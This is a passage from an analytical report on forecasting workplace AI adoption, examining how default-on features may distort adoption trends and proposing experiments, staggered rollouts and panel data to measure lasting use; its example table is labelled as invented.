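Even if the objection is right, chosen use would take much longer to reach 50% than the 2.6 years that the fitted line predicted. If all 8 points of people added in the third year become willing users, and they influence others as much as the earlier users did, chosen use starts at 22.4%. At the old slope of 0.21, it then reaches 50% in 6.0 years. If only a quarter of them become willing users, it takes 7.9 years. The fitted line gives a shorter time because it extends the increase from a single launch as if there were a launch every year. For use to follow that line, the company would need another launch that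 added about 5.5 points the next year and one that added about 6.5 points the year after.

Defaults could also raise the slope of the adoption curve. If AI in office software changes how a whole team works, colleagues who never used it may have to start, and use would then grow faster even after the initial jump at launch. A forecaster could therefore treat each launch as a separate event, with its own date, reach and share of people who stay, and use the curve only for growth between launches.

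### Data that could tell the two apart

A company could measure the share of people who stay with an AI panel by turning it on for a random half of its business customers for three months, then turning it off unless people ask to keep it. The other half could turn it on themselves at any time during the experiment.

| | Default-on for three months | Never default-on | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
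| Use during the three months | 23% | 15% | 8 points |
| Use three months after the default ends | 18% | 16% | 2 points |

In this invented example, a quarter of the extra use lasts. The company should randomise whole organisations instead of individual employees, because people who discover the panel may show it to colleagues. If those colleagues were in the other group, their use would make the default's effect look smaller than it was.

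Asking everyone to choose at the end, as in the search experiment, would be better still, because some people who liked the panel won't bother to find the switch.

Companies often release features to some customers before others, and these staggered launches can provide similar evidence without an experiment. If use was growing at the same rate among customers who get a feature in January and those who get it in July, the gap between the groups in spring shows the immediate effect of the launch. If use then grows faster in the January group, exposure also raises the growth rate. After July both groups have the feature, so the comparison can't show how much use would continue if the feature were not on by default.

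Individual usage histories could show whether someone's first accidental or imposed use led to deliberate use later. Epoch AI has unusually detailed ChatGPT records for 5,000 American panel members from December 2022 to December 2025. But it recruited people who used ChatGPT in 2026, so anyone who tried it in 2023 and gave up for good is missing. A study of how many people keep using AI has to start with everyone who was exposed to it, including those who closed the tool and never opened it again.
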